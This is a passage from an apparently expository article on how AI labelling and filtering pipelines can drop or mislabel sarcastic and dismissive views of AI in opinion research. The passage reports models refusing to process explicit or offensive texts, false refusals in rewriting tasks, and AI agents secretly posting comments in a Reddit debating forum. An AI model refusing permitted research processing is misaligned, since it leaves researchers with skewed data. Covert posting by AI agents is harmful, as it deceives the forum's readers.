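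The video collection began with a search for keywords related to positive or negative sentiment about AI. The choice of keywords already affects the balance of positive and negative videos, since a longer or better list of positive keywords would find more positive ones. The article does not include the list.

Whisper, a speech-recognition program, then transcribed the videos, and two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, classified them in several passes. The first pass filtered for relevance and stance. The second, which the author calls "precision-first", rechecked the results strictly and gave each a confidence score. The final pass assigned each video to one topic from a fixed list. The author set the thresholds by comparing the models' output with hand-checked samples, and weighted each topic by how many views its videos had.

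A transcript leaves out the eye-roll, the mocking voice and whatever is on the screen, so the models may have had less evidence of sarcasm than an ordinary viewer. The precision-first check keeps a video only if the model is confident, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but lowers recall. This could add to the problem if the models are less confident about ironic videos, because the check would then remove more of them. The article doesn't report how many videos each pass removed, how accurate the models were on the hand-checked samples, or whether those samples included any rejected videos.

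Videos that embrace AI outnumbered those that oppose it by about 3 to 1. The author calls the two groups "adopters" and "resisters" because, after watching a great many of the videos, positive and negative seemed too crude. These were the largest topics:

| Adopting videos | Share | Resisting videos | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI memes and effects | 43% | Creative theft | 22% |
| Career and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
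| Creative tools | 15% | Job displacement | 13% |
| Education and learning | 8% | "I hate AI" | 13% |
| AI companionship | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Breakthrough science | 1% | Energy and data centers | 6% |

The models kept a lot of hostile content. One category is for general contempt for AI and includes a video calling anyone who uses it immoral. But the listed topics cover only 81% of resisting content, compared with 96% of adopting content, so nearly a fifth of the resisting content is left undescribed.

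The adopter and resister groups describe attitudes to AI, which are different from dismissal of AI risk. A comedian who mocks predictions of doom might count as an adopter, fail the relevance filter, or be coded under existential risk for mentioning it. Someone who calls chatbots useless would presumably count as a resister, but may be the least afraid of AI.

The memes are the weakest part of the 3 to 1 ratio of adopting to resisting videos. They are mostly silly AI-generated clips, such as dancing pandas, and making or watching one doesn't require any opinion about AI. One reader commented that counting them as positive mixes the form of a video with its content, and that using AI to make a clip should be measured separately from what people think of the technology. If the ratio and the topic shares are calculated on the same basis, which is not entirely clear, removing the memes lowers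 the ratio to about 1.7 to 1, even with all other labels unchanged.

Another reader objected to the use of view counts. Algorithms show people videos they never asked for, and some viewers watch in order to sneer. A clip with two million views and a comment section full of complaints about "AI slop" would receive the same label as one that viewers loved. In this reader's view, the study measures what creators have an incentive to make. The author had partly conceded the point by writing that the ratio doesn't mean sentiment towards AI is positive in general. The objection is serious for anyone looking for dismissive opinions, because many of them would be in the comments, which the study did not classify.

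### Public comments to a US agency

The oldest of the four projects is also the best documented. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public how to hold AI systems accountable and counted more than 1,440 unique comments in reply. Imbue, an AI company, analysed the comments from individuals with GPT-4 and tested Claude 2 as an alternative. Both models date from 2023, so the project's error rates apply to technology that is long out of date. Its procedures are still worth studying because Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC* explains almost every step, including the ones that failed.

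#### What Imbue left out

Imbue removed 64 comments by fixed rules and kept 1,198. It removed 30 comments of 75 characters or fewer, 15 longer than 20,000 characters, 14 duplicates, three that were not in English, and two that contained only images. The invented joke from the first section, about a chatbot that will kill us all right after it learns to count, is 67 characters long, so the minimum length rule would have removed it.

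Unusually, Imbue manually reviewed the comments this filter excluded to make sure that leaving them out did not substantially change the conclusions. This was feasible because there were so few. Even so, the company called the bias from such filters "particularly pernicious" and advised future projects with higher stakes to think about it.

Imbue first asked the models for summaries, but abandoned this because the summaries often hid important content and did not accurately reflect the commenter's worries. It then tried a five-point scale, found the answers unreliable, and settled on 15 questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "unsure".

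Most of the questions ask whether the author expresses a particular concern, such as loss of privacy or copyright infringement. None asks whether the author thinks the concerns are exaggerated. A letter arguing that AI risk is science fiction would therefore get "no" on nearly every question, much like a letter that only thanks the agency for its time. Imbue added a question about how optimistic the author was, but only for human readers, because the model had performed poorly on sentiment in early tests.

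#### How it checked the labels

Imbue's staff wrote reference labels for 18 comments, chosen so that the model had answered every question "yes" for at least one comment and "no" for at least one other. The company also paid 406 people to answer the questions. Together they covered 929 comments, which excluded any over 2,000 characters to limit their reading. On the 18 reference comments, GPT-4's answers were slightly closer to the staff's than the paid readers' were, but the difference may have been due to chance.

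Eighteen comments are too few to measure how well the model detects rare views. If only one comment expresses a concern, the model's recall for that concern can only be 0% or 100%.

Imbue also made agreement easier to reach. It removed or rewrote questions on which people disagreed or were mostly unsure, until the answers to all 18 reference comments were unambiguous. It discarded the work of participants whose answers differed too much from the reference labels or from those of other readers of the same comments, and recruited replacements. These are normal ways to remove vague questions and careless participants, but they could also remove the one reader in three who noticed that a comment was a joke. The published agreement therefore covers only the questions and participants that remained.

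Even after this selection, people agreed least on whether an author was concerned about AI behaving out of control or lacking human values, the two questions closest to AI risk. They agreed most on whether the author was an artist or a programmer, which commenters usually state outright.

Both GPT-4 and the human readers reported concerns that the commenter had not expressed more often than they missed concerns that the commenter had expressed. This is the opposite of softening, but it could still hide dismissive views, because a comment that mentions killer robots to laugh at them might be recorded as fear of them.

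Imbue saw the opposite bias with earlier prompts or a different model. Adding a few sentences to the prompt also changed the errors the same model made. Telling the model to reason before answering led it to invent evidence and report even more concerns that weren't there. Adding a step in which the model criticized its own reasoning sharply increased the number of "unsure" answers. The plainest prompt worked as well as any other.

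#### What the comments contained

Imbue's *The need for trust* describes the comments as overwhelmingly negative, with three quarters calling for regulation. Copyright and people's incomes came up much more often than uncontrollable AI. Two thirds of the comments described harm to some group, while only 9% described harm to the commenter.

Artists made up 21% of the commenters but only 1.6% of the American workforce. Claude's users were mostly positive while the commenters were mostly gloomy, and the obvious explanation is that different kinds of people chose to speak. Imbue likewise wrote that its data can show that some people hold a view, but not how common that view is in the population.

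### Posts about AI in health care

A model provider's content policy can also filter out posts, even if the researchers didn't intend it to. For *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era* (2026), researchers sent 394,533 posts from 2023 on X, formerly Twitter, to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but OpenAI's policy on violence, illegal activity and adult content excluded several thousand explicit posts. Angry posts seem more likely than cheerful ones to break such a policy, but the loss was too small to matter much here. The model labelled 65% of the posts positive and 9% negative, and even if all of the roughly 6,500 missing posts were negative, the negative share would only rise to about 11%. The researchers tested the model on 150 human-labelled posts for each category. Its weighted F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.61 to 0.71. GPT-4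 did better in every category, but they chose the older model to save money. The test sets contained equal numbers of each label, so a third of the sentiment posts were negative, a much larger share than the model found in the full collection. One category covered whether a post indicated that AI is safe, so the study could record the view that AI is harmless. But the researchers dropped two other categories, accessibility and importance, because they found too few posts denying that AI was accessible or important to test the model on, so those views are missing from the results.

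The table compares what the four projects reported about their filters and their human checks.

| Study | What was removed | Who or what removed it | Did people read the removals? | Was agreement with people published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interviews | People who did not answer the concerns question; number not given in the article | Not stated in the article; Claude helped, according to a news summary | Not stated in the article | Not in the article, which leaves its detailed methods to an appendix |
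| Free Systems, videos | Irrelevant videos and those without a confident label; number not given | Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 | People checked samples, but the article does not state whether these included removals | No |
| Imbue, public comments | 64 comments that were very short, very long, duplicated, not in English or only images | Fixed rules | Yes | Yes, on 18 reference comments, with false positives and false negatives |
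| *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era*, posts on X | Duplicates and several thousand explicit posts | The researchers' cleaning rules and OpenAI's content policy | Not stated | Yes, on 150 posts per category |

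## Do relevance and quality filters remove dismissive comments?

Wrongly removed comments are harder to find than wrong labels, because a mislabelled comment stays in the data, where anyone can reread it, while a removed comment is normally missing from the file that researchers analyse and publish. Of the four projects just described, only Imbue reported reading the comments its filter removed.

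The usual accuracy tests also miss these losses. Researchers often test a model only on comments that passed the filter, so the model could match human coders on every one even if the filter had dropped a third of the jokes. The filter's precision doesn't measure the loss because it depends only on the comments the filter kept. Recall does, but calculating it requires someone to read a sample of the discarded comments.

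No published study seems to have measured how often filters remove dismissive views of AI. The available evidence is the filtering rules researchers have used, which often show what kinds of comments might be removed, and a few tests on other kinds of text.

### How a dismissive comment can disappear

The simplest filter is a minimum length. A cut-off like Imbue's removes many one-line jokes, but it would also remove a worried comment such as "This scares me", so it distorts the result only if dismissive people write less than worried ones. This is a guess, but they may well write less, because a person who thinks a danger is real has more to explain than one who thinks it is silly.

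A rule that works for one kind of text can also fail on another. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias in chatbot answers, dropped every answer that was under 50 characters or contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", because chatbots use these phrases to decline requests. The same rule applied to public comments would delete "I can't take any of this seriously, it's a chatbot with a marketing department".

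Other comments disappear because they look off-topic. Readers can tell that "So the crypto guys found a new hobby" is about AI only if they know which article it appeared under. Models can misjudge the topic of ordinary posts too. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) tested several models on Bengali social media posts, including 84 that people had assigned to a specific subject such as technology or the economy. On average, the models put 57% of these 84 posts in a fallback category such as "Other". At that rate, a pipeline that kept only posts labelled "technology" would lose more than half of the posts it wanted, whatever view they expressed.

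Some filters remove anything unclear. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded ChatGPT conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. The unclassifiable ones were mostly inputs too ambiguous to categorise. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how chatbots fail, but in a collection of opinions the same rule would remove deliberate irony along with gibberish.

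Surveys also screen for low effort. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), which surveyed software engineers about their use of language models, excluded people who finished unusually fast, contradicted themselves or answered in a pattern, all standard signs of inattention. But someone who finds the idea of AI addiction absurd might also quickly choose "strongly disagree" for every item and be excluded.

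Screening of this kind can remove many responses. *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), another survey of software professionals, received 297 responses and kept 131. Many of the other 166 were presumably incomplete or came from people who did not qualify. If the people excluded were more sceptical of AI than those kept, the survey overstated the profession's enthusiasm for it.

### When does a loss change the result?

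Suppose that a share p of all comments is dismissive, and that a filter keeps a fraction d of the dismissive comments and a fraction k of the others. The dismissive comments that remain make up pd of the original collection, and the other comments that remain make up (1 − p)k. Dividing the dismissive part by the total gives the share that researchers will measure:

measured share = pd / (pd + (1 − p)k)

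If 200 of 1,000 comments are dismissive, p is 20%. With d at 0.70 and k at 0.95, the filter keeps 140 of the dismissive comments and 760 of the other 800, so the measured share is 140 out of 900, or 15.6%. Keeping 90% of all comments would look careful in a methods section, yet the dismissive share fell by more than a fifth. Of the 100 discarded comments, 60 are dismissive, a much higher share than among those kept.

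If d and k are equal, they cancel out and the measured share is p. For example, if the true dismissive share is 20%, a filter that removes half of all comments regardless of view leaves the share at about 20% and only makes the estimate noisier. The table applies the formula to several invented filters, using the same true share of 20%.

| Dismissive comments kept (d) | Other comments kept (k) | All comments kept | Measured dismissive share |
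|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 20.0% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 15.6% |
| 40% | 90% | 80% | 10.0% |
| 95% | 70% | 75% | 25.3% |

The total number of comments a filter keeps is a poor guide to how much it distorts the percentage. The filter that keeps 90% of comments distorts it, even though the filter that discards half of them does not.

The last row shows a filter that exaggerates dismissal. This could happen if researchers kept only highly upvoted comments from a forum whose members enjoy sneering. It could also happen if a filter removed long personal stories about work or family as off-topic but kept short jibes because they contained the word "AI".

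When a study reports only how many texts it removed, readers can still calculate the lowest and highest possible share of dismissive comments. In the worked example, 140 of the 900 remaining comments are dismissive, and anywhere from none to all of the 100 removed comments could be. The true share of all 1,000 comments is therefore between 14% and 24%.

The same calculation gives a much wider range for Anthropic's interviews. About 11% of the 80,508 people in the results had no concern about AI, and according to Particle.news the filtering began with 112,846 responses. The share with no concern before filtering would be about 8% if everyone who was dropped had a concern, and about 37% if none of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but these figures alone are not enough to narrow the range.

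### Strict filters and uncertain jokes

Researchers can also discard every comment with a model confidence score below a cut-off, as the "precision-first" check did in the study of TikTok and YouTube videos. A stricter cut-off raises precision, but if jokes tend to get lower scores than earnest comments, it also widens the gap between the share of jokes discarded and the share of earnest comments discarded.

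Suppose 20% of relevant comments are dismissive. If a lenient cut-off keeps 90% of the dismissive comments and 95% of the others, the measured share is 19.1%, which is close enough for most purposes. A stricter cut-off might keep 55% of the dismissive comments and 85% of the others. The measured share would then fall to 13.9%, but researchers who looked only at precision would still prefer the stricter cut-off.

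Strict filtering is reasonable when researchers need clean examples and don't intend to calculate percentages from them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of test questions for chatbots, started with 1,442,077 deduplicated English conversations. A small model kept 560,969 of them as plausible casual chat, and increasingly capable models then narrowed the collection further. The final set only has to contain good test questions, so it doesn't matter that it differs from the conversations it came from.

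In an opinion study, a series of filters like this would compound small differences. A single filter that keeps 90% of dismissive comments and 97% of the rest lowers the share of dismissive comments from a true 20% to 18.8%. Three such filters in a row lower it to 16.6%. Someone who tested each filter separately might find them all acceptable.

### A model's off-topic check against two people

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (Hua, Lin and Hsieh, 2026) provides a rare direct comparison between a model's filter and human judgement. The study examines how others reply when someone praises or criticises an absent person or agent. It compares PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board where people write in Mandarin, with Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post in English.

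Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the replies in 278 threads as agreeing, challenging, adding something neutral, asking for more gossip, or off-topic. The researchers left the off-topic replies out of their percentages. They told the model to judge a joke by what it does in context, so they had evidently thought about irony.

The model marked 48.4% of the replies on Moltbook as off-topic, compared with 4.7% on PTT. Much of the Moltbook material was junk. Of the 224 replies removed from Moltbook, 65 could be excluded without judgement, such as those that read only "Deleted comment".

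To test the filter, two people independently judged 40 replies. From each site, the researchers chose ten replies the model had removed and ten it had kept.

| Replies tested | Model and annotator A agreed | Model and annotator B agreed | A and B agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTT, written by people (20) | 60% | 65% | 95% |
| Moltbook, written by AI agents (20) | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Both sites (40) | 68%, kappa 0.35 | 70%, kappa 0.40 | 98%, kappa 0.92 |

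The two people disagreed on one of the 40 replies, while the model disagreed with each of them on 12 or 13. Because half of the replies in the sample were removals, a coin toss would have matched either annotator about half the time. The even split makes errors easier to find, but it also means these kappas can't be compared with those from a random sample.

In most of the errors, the model removed replies that both annotators judged on-topic. Hua and colleagues write that nearly all of these removals came from Moltbook, but this is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which the model's labels matched people's less often on PTT. If the errors on PTT were of the same kind, the annotators would have kept seven or eight of the ten human-written replies the model removed.

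Even if three quarters of the removals were mistakes, the effect on PTT would be small. The model removed so few replies there that restoring three quarters of them would add back only about 3.5% of the total. On Moltbook, almost as many replies were removed as kept, so similar mistakes could change every percentage.

By the model's labels, 26.2% of on-topic replies on PTT challenged the original judgement, compared with 10.0% on Moltbook, a ratio of 2.6. When the researchers adjusted for the errors the annotators had found in both the filter and the "challenge" labels, the ratio fell to between 1.0 and 2.4, depending on the assumptions. Every estimate was uncertain enough to be compatible with no difference, so the researchers stopped relying on that comparison. Their main finding, that a larger share of human threads contain at least one challenge, kept the same direction under every adjustment,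 though some of those estimates were also compatible with no difference.

The filter was also less stable than the labels. PTT replies carry a tag showing approval, disapproval or neither, which the model was told to ignore. When the researchers deleted the tags and reran the model, its two sets of answers agreed almost perfectly on which replies were challenges and which were agreement (kappa 0.94), but less well on which were off-topic (0.72). On Moltbook, where the input had not changed, kappa for the off-topic decisions was 0.92.

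This test is evidence that a recent, capable model can remove relevant replies that people would readily keep. It doesn't measure the public's view of AI, because AI agents wrote half of the replies, all of the threads were about gossip, and the sample is tiny. It also doesn't show whether the wrongly removed replies were more dismissive than the others.

People don't always agree so well about relevance. Another filter in the same study selected posts for the gossip data based on whether they judged someone who was absent. Two people agreed on only half of 60 posts. A relevance filter for AI risk could be just as hard to apply if its definition leaves open whether a jibe about tech billionaires counts.

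### Filters that work as intended

A filter can remove half of the material without making any mistakes. Deep Ganguli, who led Anthropic's societal impacts team, told Axios that the company reduces its sample to "only conversations that are actually about work" for its reports on how people use Claude in the economy (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025).

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) used an openly available OpenAI model to filter about 1.7 million chats, and the model rejected 53% of them as unrelated to work. The exact share would probably differ for Claude's users, who may chat less casually than the people in research datasets.

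The figure measures what people do with chatbots, not what they value or fear. Removing personal conversations is right for a study of work and misleads only when someone presents the result as a picture of all AI use. Opinion studies can make the same mistake. If researchers tell a model to extract concerns about AI, as Liu and colleagues did, it should leave out people who have none. The percentages then describe only people with concerns, so a headline about "what the public thinks of AI" would overstate public alarm even if the model followed its instructions perfectly.

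Outsiders can rarely check a company's filter, because they don't have the conversations it removed. Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, describes the AI Observatory, a project by researchers at MIT, Stanford and other institutions that combined seven existing datasets into a collection of 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models. This gives outsiders a second view of how people use AI, but it does not include the conversations that a particular company filtered out. In *Enabling independent research*, Anthropic describes letting three outside groups run privacy-preserving analyses of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. Similar access to the interviews that Anthropic dropped from its study of hopes and fears would let outsiders estimate how many of them were dismissive.

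### When a model refuses to process a comment

Abusive comments can be missing from the results because a model refuses to process them. The study of health care posts lost several thousand explicit posts to OpenAI's content policy, too few to matter much in that study. Refusals would matter more if they were common and mainly affected comments on one side of an argument.

The evidence on tone comes from tasks in which models rewrite texts rather than label them. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) had models turn hateful or toxic texts into harmless ones, and examined the texts they wrongly refused. Across three datasets, the refused texts were generally more toxic than average, but in one dataset the texts that two of the models refused were slightly less toxic than average, though still highly toxic.

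Researchers may then remove the refused texts from their analysis. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), language models edited posts people had written about controversial subjects. The models refused to edit some offensive posts, and the researchers removed those cases to avoid biasing their results. This is understandable, because a refusal message is not an edited post, but if models refuse the harshest posts most often, the remaining posts are milder than the original collection.

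They used another model to detect the refusals, asked it twice about each text, and removed the text if either answer was "yes". Asking twice catches more refusals but also removes more valid edits. If one answer wrongly flags 5% of valid edits, two independent answers would flag almost 10%.

Filtering out abusive comments can remove worried comments as well as dismissive ones. Someone who swears at "doomers" is probably dismissive, but someone who swears at AI executives may be terrified of what those executives are building. The effect on the totals depends on which group swears more, which could easily vary between forums.

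Recent models also seem to refuse labelling tasks very rarely. When Hua and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether each of 1,500 Moltbook posts was gossip, it refused none of them. They report one refusal in a separate sample of 400. AI agents wrote those posts, which were probably less abusive than an angry comment section, so the refusal rate for public comments could be higher. Refusals are easy to count because each one leaves a record in the model's output, but a dismissive comment labelled "off-topic" is harder to detect because spam gets the same label.

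## Do models misread sarcasm and soften strong opinions?

After a sarcastic comment passes the filter, a model can still mislabel it in two ways. It can take the words literally, so that "Oh no, the autocomplete is coming for us" counts as fear of AI. It can also recognise the mockery but choose a milder label, such as "neutral".

When a model takes a sarcastic comment literally, it counts the comment for the opposite side, as with the chatbot joke in the first section. For example, "Great, the people getting rich from it will tell us when to stop" gets counted as trust in AI companies. Softening a strong opinion only removes the comment from its own side's count.

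Researchers can partly tell the two errors apart by checking which wrong label the model assigned. A label opposite to the correct one suggests that the model read sarcasm literally. A neutral label is more ambiguous, because the model might have softened a strong opinion or failed to interpret the joke.

### People barely agree on what is sarcastic

In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) had 33 people and seven language models rate 100 short texts on five-point scales. The researchers wrote or adapted 25 texts for each of sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. The human raters were mostly academics from 18 European countries. The models, which included GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, rated every text on three consecutive days in August 2024. The table shows agreement within each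 group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| | Agreement among people | Agreement among models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

People agreed so little about sarcasm (an alpha of 0.25) that there was hardly a correct answer to judge the models against. This was partly because the sentences came without context. The researchers considered "You've really outdone yourself this time" very sarcastic, but a proud parent could say it sincerely. The choice of texts may also have lowered alpha. People's sarcasm ratings were less spread out than their sentiment ratings, and the same amount of disagreement lowers alpha more when the texts are alike.

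The models rated sarcasm about as high as people did, averaging 3.89 against 3.75, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 averaged 4.36 and Gemini 3.19. Llama averaged 4.11, and its ratings varied so little that it apparently gave almost every sentence a 4, although the set included literal statements such as simple praise for an app's new features. A model that rates this way would miss few sarcastic comments, but it would also label sincere ones as sarcastic.

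GPT-4's sarcasm ratings also changed considerably from day to day, with an intraclass correlation of 0.30, where 1 means no change. Its ratings on the other three scales barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.98. Researchers who used GPT-4 to pick out sarcastic comments could have ended up with a noticeably different set the next day.

### Near-perfect scores on invented posts

Models look much better on ContentBench, a test set that Haman introduced in February 2026. It has 1,000 short posts about academic research, in five categories: sarcastic critique, genuine critique, genuine praise, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. Half of the posts are split evenly among the categories, and the other 500 are sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had misclassified. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels on about 97 to 99% of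 all the posts, and five of them correctly classified all 500 difficult posts.

Those were the best of 59 models. On the balanced half, the average model found only 52% of the sarcastic posts, compared with 93 to 96% in each other category. In one post, the writer claims to be "deeply impressed" by a study that raised scores by 0.8 points on a 100-point test. Only 11 models recognised the sarcasm, and the other 48 labelled the post genuine praise. Llama 3.2 3B, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, found 4% of the difficult sarcastic posts.

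Mistaking sarcasm for praise can make a two-to-one majority look like a nearly even split. In the balanced half, 200 posts criticise research and 100 praise it. A model that recognised 52% of the sarcastic posts and mistook the other 48 for praise would count 152 critical posts and 148 approving ones, if it made no other mistakes.

Even the best scores may overstate how well a model would do on real comments. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman told them to write text that a person would interpret easily but an ordinary classifier would get wrong. The posts are around 80 words long, and the sarcasm is always exaggerated praise for something that the post itself shows to be weak. Each post therefore contains the evidence a reader needs to recognize the sarcasm, which a real comment like "wow, so scary" under an article about AI does not.

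Haman required three leading models to agree on each post, which also excluded any joke that even one of them misread. This rule removed only 18 of 518 candidates for the balanced half, so the posts were evidently easy for strong models from the start. How the posts were written probably matters more here than the unanimity rule.

A good argument for the rule is that when people agree as little as they did in the study by Bojić and colleagues, a model that "fails" may only have disagreed with an unreliable annotator. Haman argues that on unambiguous posts, disagreement is more likely to be the model's mistake. He also says that his results apply only to clear cases and do not show that models match trained human coders. Even so, his results show that findings about GPT-3.5 Turbo's trouble with irony no longer apply to good current models.

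### Tests on comments that people wrote

In *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026) tested models on synthetic and natural sarcasm. The models were almost perfect on synthetic text but did no better than guessing on language that people had produced naturally. The study probably did not include the strongest commercial models, because it examined the models' internal activity, which outsiders can normally do only with openly available models. The result is still a serious warning against relying on a synthetic test.

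Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) describes research that found a smaller gap between people and a model. The research uses 1.3 million comments from Reddit, where people often end a sarcastic comment with the tag "/s". An earlier team had five people judge whether comments were sarcastic, and they were right 83% of the time. The model behind ChatGPT, probably an early version, was right about 70% of the time without extra training.

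The "/s" tag is useful as a reference label because it comes from the writer, who knows what the comment meant. But people presumably add it when they fear that readers will miss the joke, so tagged comments may be harder to interpret than most. Sarcastic comments without the tag may also be labelled sincere, which would penalise any annotator who spotted the sarcasm.

Newer models seem to score lower on real posts than on ContentBench. The industry website AIMultiple tested several on emotion, hatefulness, irony, offensiveness and sentiment in its *sentiment analysis benchmark*. GPT 5.5 had the highest average accuracy, at 80%, and scored at least 73% on every task. The highest score by any model on any task was 82%, for hatefulness, so no model scored above 82% on irony. This is weaker evidence than an academic study, and some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference labels.

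For an opinion study, recording the writer's position correctly matters more than detecting irony. *StanceEval 2026* (2026) reports on a competition in which teams built systems to detect the stance of Arabic social media posts. Sarcasm caused a substantial share of the errors on two topics, women driving and a trimester system. People expressed fierce opposition through lavish praise, mock congratulations and religious blessings, and systems that took the words literally got the stance backwards. Leading models interpreted culturally specific irony better when their instructions explained how people use it. A similar explanation might help models interpret comments about AI such as "all hail our robot overlords", which is rarely meant as an endorsement.

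In *MultiSoc-4D*, the study of Bengali posts discussed in the previous section, models on average labelled 75% of the 35 sarcastic posts as not sarcastic and 80% of the 46 hateful posts as not hateful. They also gave 46% of the 184 positive or negative posts a fallback label such as "neutral". *MultiSoc-4D* describes this as a "conservative bias". The samples are small, and the results don't show whether the models misunderstood the posts or understood them and chose the safer label.

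### Hostility without rude words

Many cynical comments accuse someone of bad motives in ordinary language, without irony or rudeness, and a model may fail to detect the hostility. Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Collaborative human-AI risk annotation* when they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label comments from an online discussion experiment as civil or uncivil.

They tried four prompts on 50 comments. The last prompt included a conversation in which a person had pointed out what the model was missing.

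| What the prompt contained | Agreement with the human coder | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A one-line instruction | 66% | 0.26 |
| Definitions of incivility | 72% | 0.48 |
| Definitions and examples | 78% | 0.54 |
| Definitions, examples and the corrective conversation | 86% | 0.71 |
| For comparison, two human coders | 88% | 0.76 |

The model could recognise sarcasm when it came with an open insult, but it missed implicit hostility, even though the definitions said a disparaging remark could be implicit. For example, it missed the hostility in a remark that a man was "hoping to stir up the same frenzy and ride that wave", and changed its answer only after someone asked it about those words. A comment that an AI executive talks about extinction to attract investors has much the same structure.

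The improvement from 0.26 to 0.71 is large, but the sample had 50 comments, so each one changes the agreement by two percentage points. The model also introduced errors. When given examples of incivility, it labelled the question "What is your solution?" uncivil, citing insults that appeared in the examples but not in the comment.

The model sometimes detected hostility that a human coder had missed. One coder judged a remark about building "Nancy's wall" on Capitol Hill to be civil, not realising that it mocked the politician Nancy Pelosi, but the model recognised the reference. Similarly, a model trained on a lot of text about AI might interpret a jibe about a particular executive more accurately than a human coder would.

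### When opposition becomes "none"

The most direct evidence on softening comes from *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026). Kotte tested three openly available models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on tweets that people had already labelled for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. Each model has about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is very small by current standards.

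The table shows results from the plainest prompt, which asked only for a label.

| | Tweets against abortion | Hateful tweets | Share of hateful tweets missed | Share of other tweets wrongly called hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 67.5% | 43.0% | | |
| Zephyr | 27.9% | 43.0% | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Mistral | 43.9% | 75.2% | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen | 43.9% | 70.6% | 6.5% | 53.3% |

In the abortion set, 189 of the 280 tweets oppose abortion. Zephyr labelled about 78 tweets "against", so it missed at least 111 of those. All three models used the label "none" too often, which Kotte calls neutrality bias. Anyone relying on the models' labels would have concluded that a minority of these tweets opposed abortion, when two thirds did.

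The same models made the opposite error with hate speech. Mistral and Qwen labeled more than half of the harmless tweets hateful, which Kotte calls overcorrection. A study using Mistral would have reported that three quarters of the tweets were hateful.

Zephyr's total for hate speech was exactly right only because its errors happened to cancel. Of the 500 tweets, 215 were hateful. Zephyr missed about 68 of these and wrongly flagged about 68 others. If the missed tweets had mostly concerned one group of victims and the false alarms another, a comparison between the groups would have been badly wrong despite the correct total. On offensive language, the errors did not cancel. Zephyr missed 73% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the rest, a pattern Kotte calls leniency bias.

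Misreading irony doesn't seem to explain the softening. Zephyr was the best of the three models at recognising ironic tweets, with a score of 0.80 out of 1, and the worst on abortion, with 0.47. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, but this result is a reason to test separately for misread irony and softened opinions.

Kotte also tried three other prompts. One told the model that it was committed to safety and fairness, another told it that it was a deterministic text-classification function, and the last let it reason briefly before answering. The table gives the share of tweets labelled "against" abortion. The reference share is 67.5%.

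| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Safety and fairness | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% |
| Text-classification function | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% |
| Reasoning first | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% |

No prompt fixed the problem. Prompting the models to reason before answering brought Mistral ten percentage points closer to the reference share but moved Qwen further away. Many of the differences are too small to mean much, since three points is about eight tweets.

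The study is less clear about whether models soften strong opinions, because the labels record which side a tweet takes but not how strongly, and Kotte did not analyse which kinds of tweets the models got wrong. Some of the 111 or more tweets that Zephyr missed may have expressed strong opinions, while others may have hinted at a position so faintly that "none" was a reasonable answer.

The distortion also depends on whether a model softens both sides equally. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026), the automated labels were neutral for 40% of the arrogant posts and 40% of the humble ones, and they confused arrogant with humble in fewer than 2% of cases. If a model softened comments about AI at these rates, the count of dismissive comments would fall from 200 to 120, for example, and the count of worried ones from 400 to 240. Dismissive comments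 would still be a third of those with a stance, but the public would look much more indifferent than it is.

### Do models see less emotion?

Softening can also affect judgements of how heated a text is. In the study by Bojić and colleagues, people rated emotional intensity at 3.44 on average on a five-point scale, and the models rated it at 3.19. The gap varied between models. GPT-4 matched people almost exactly at 3.43, while the newer GPT-4o gave 3.24.

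*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) seems at first to support the idea that models are stricter than people about emotion. The study used Llama 3.3 70B to analyse comments that AI agents had secretly posted in a Reddit debating forum. One category was for comments in which an emotional appeal replaced reasoning. The model applied it less often than the human annotators were inclined to, and Cohen's kappa between the model and one annotator was 0.72.

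But kappa was 0.96 between the model and the other annotator and 0.76 between the two people, so the model disagreed with the first person barely more than the second person did. The codebook also excluded emotional language that merely accompanied a sound argument, so the model may have followed the rule more closely. This is weak evidence that the model failed to recognize emotion, and even weaker evidence about how models read angry people, because AI had written the comments.

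### War posts that models called neutral

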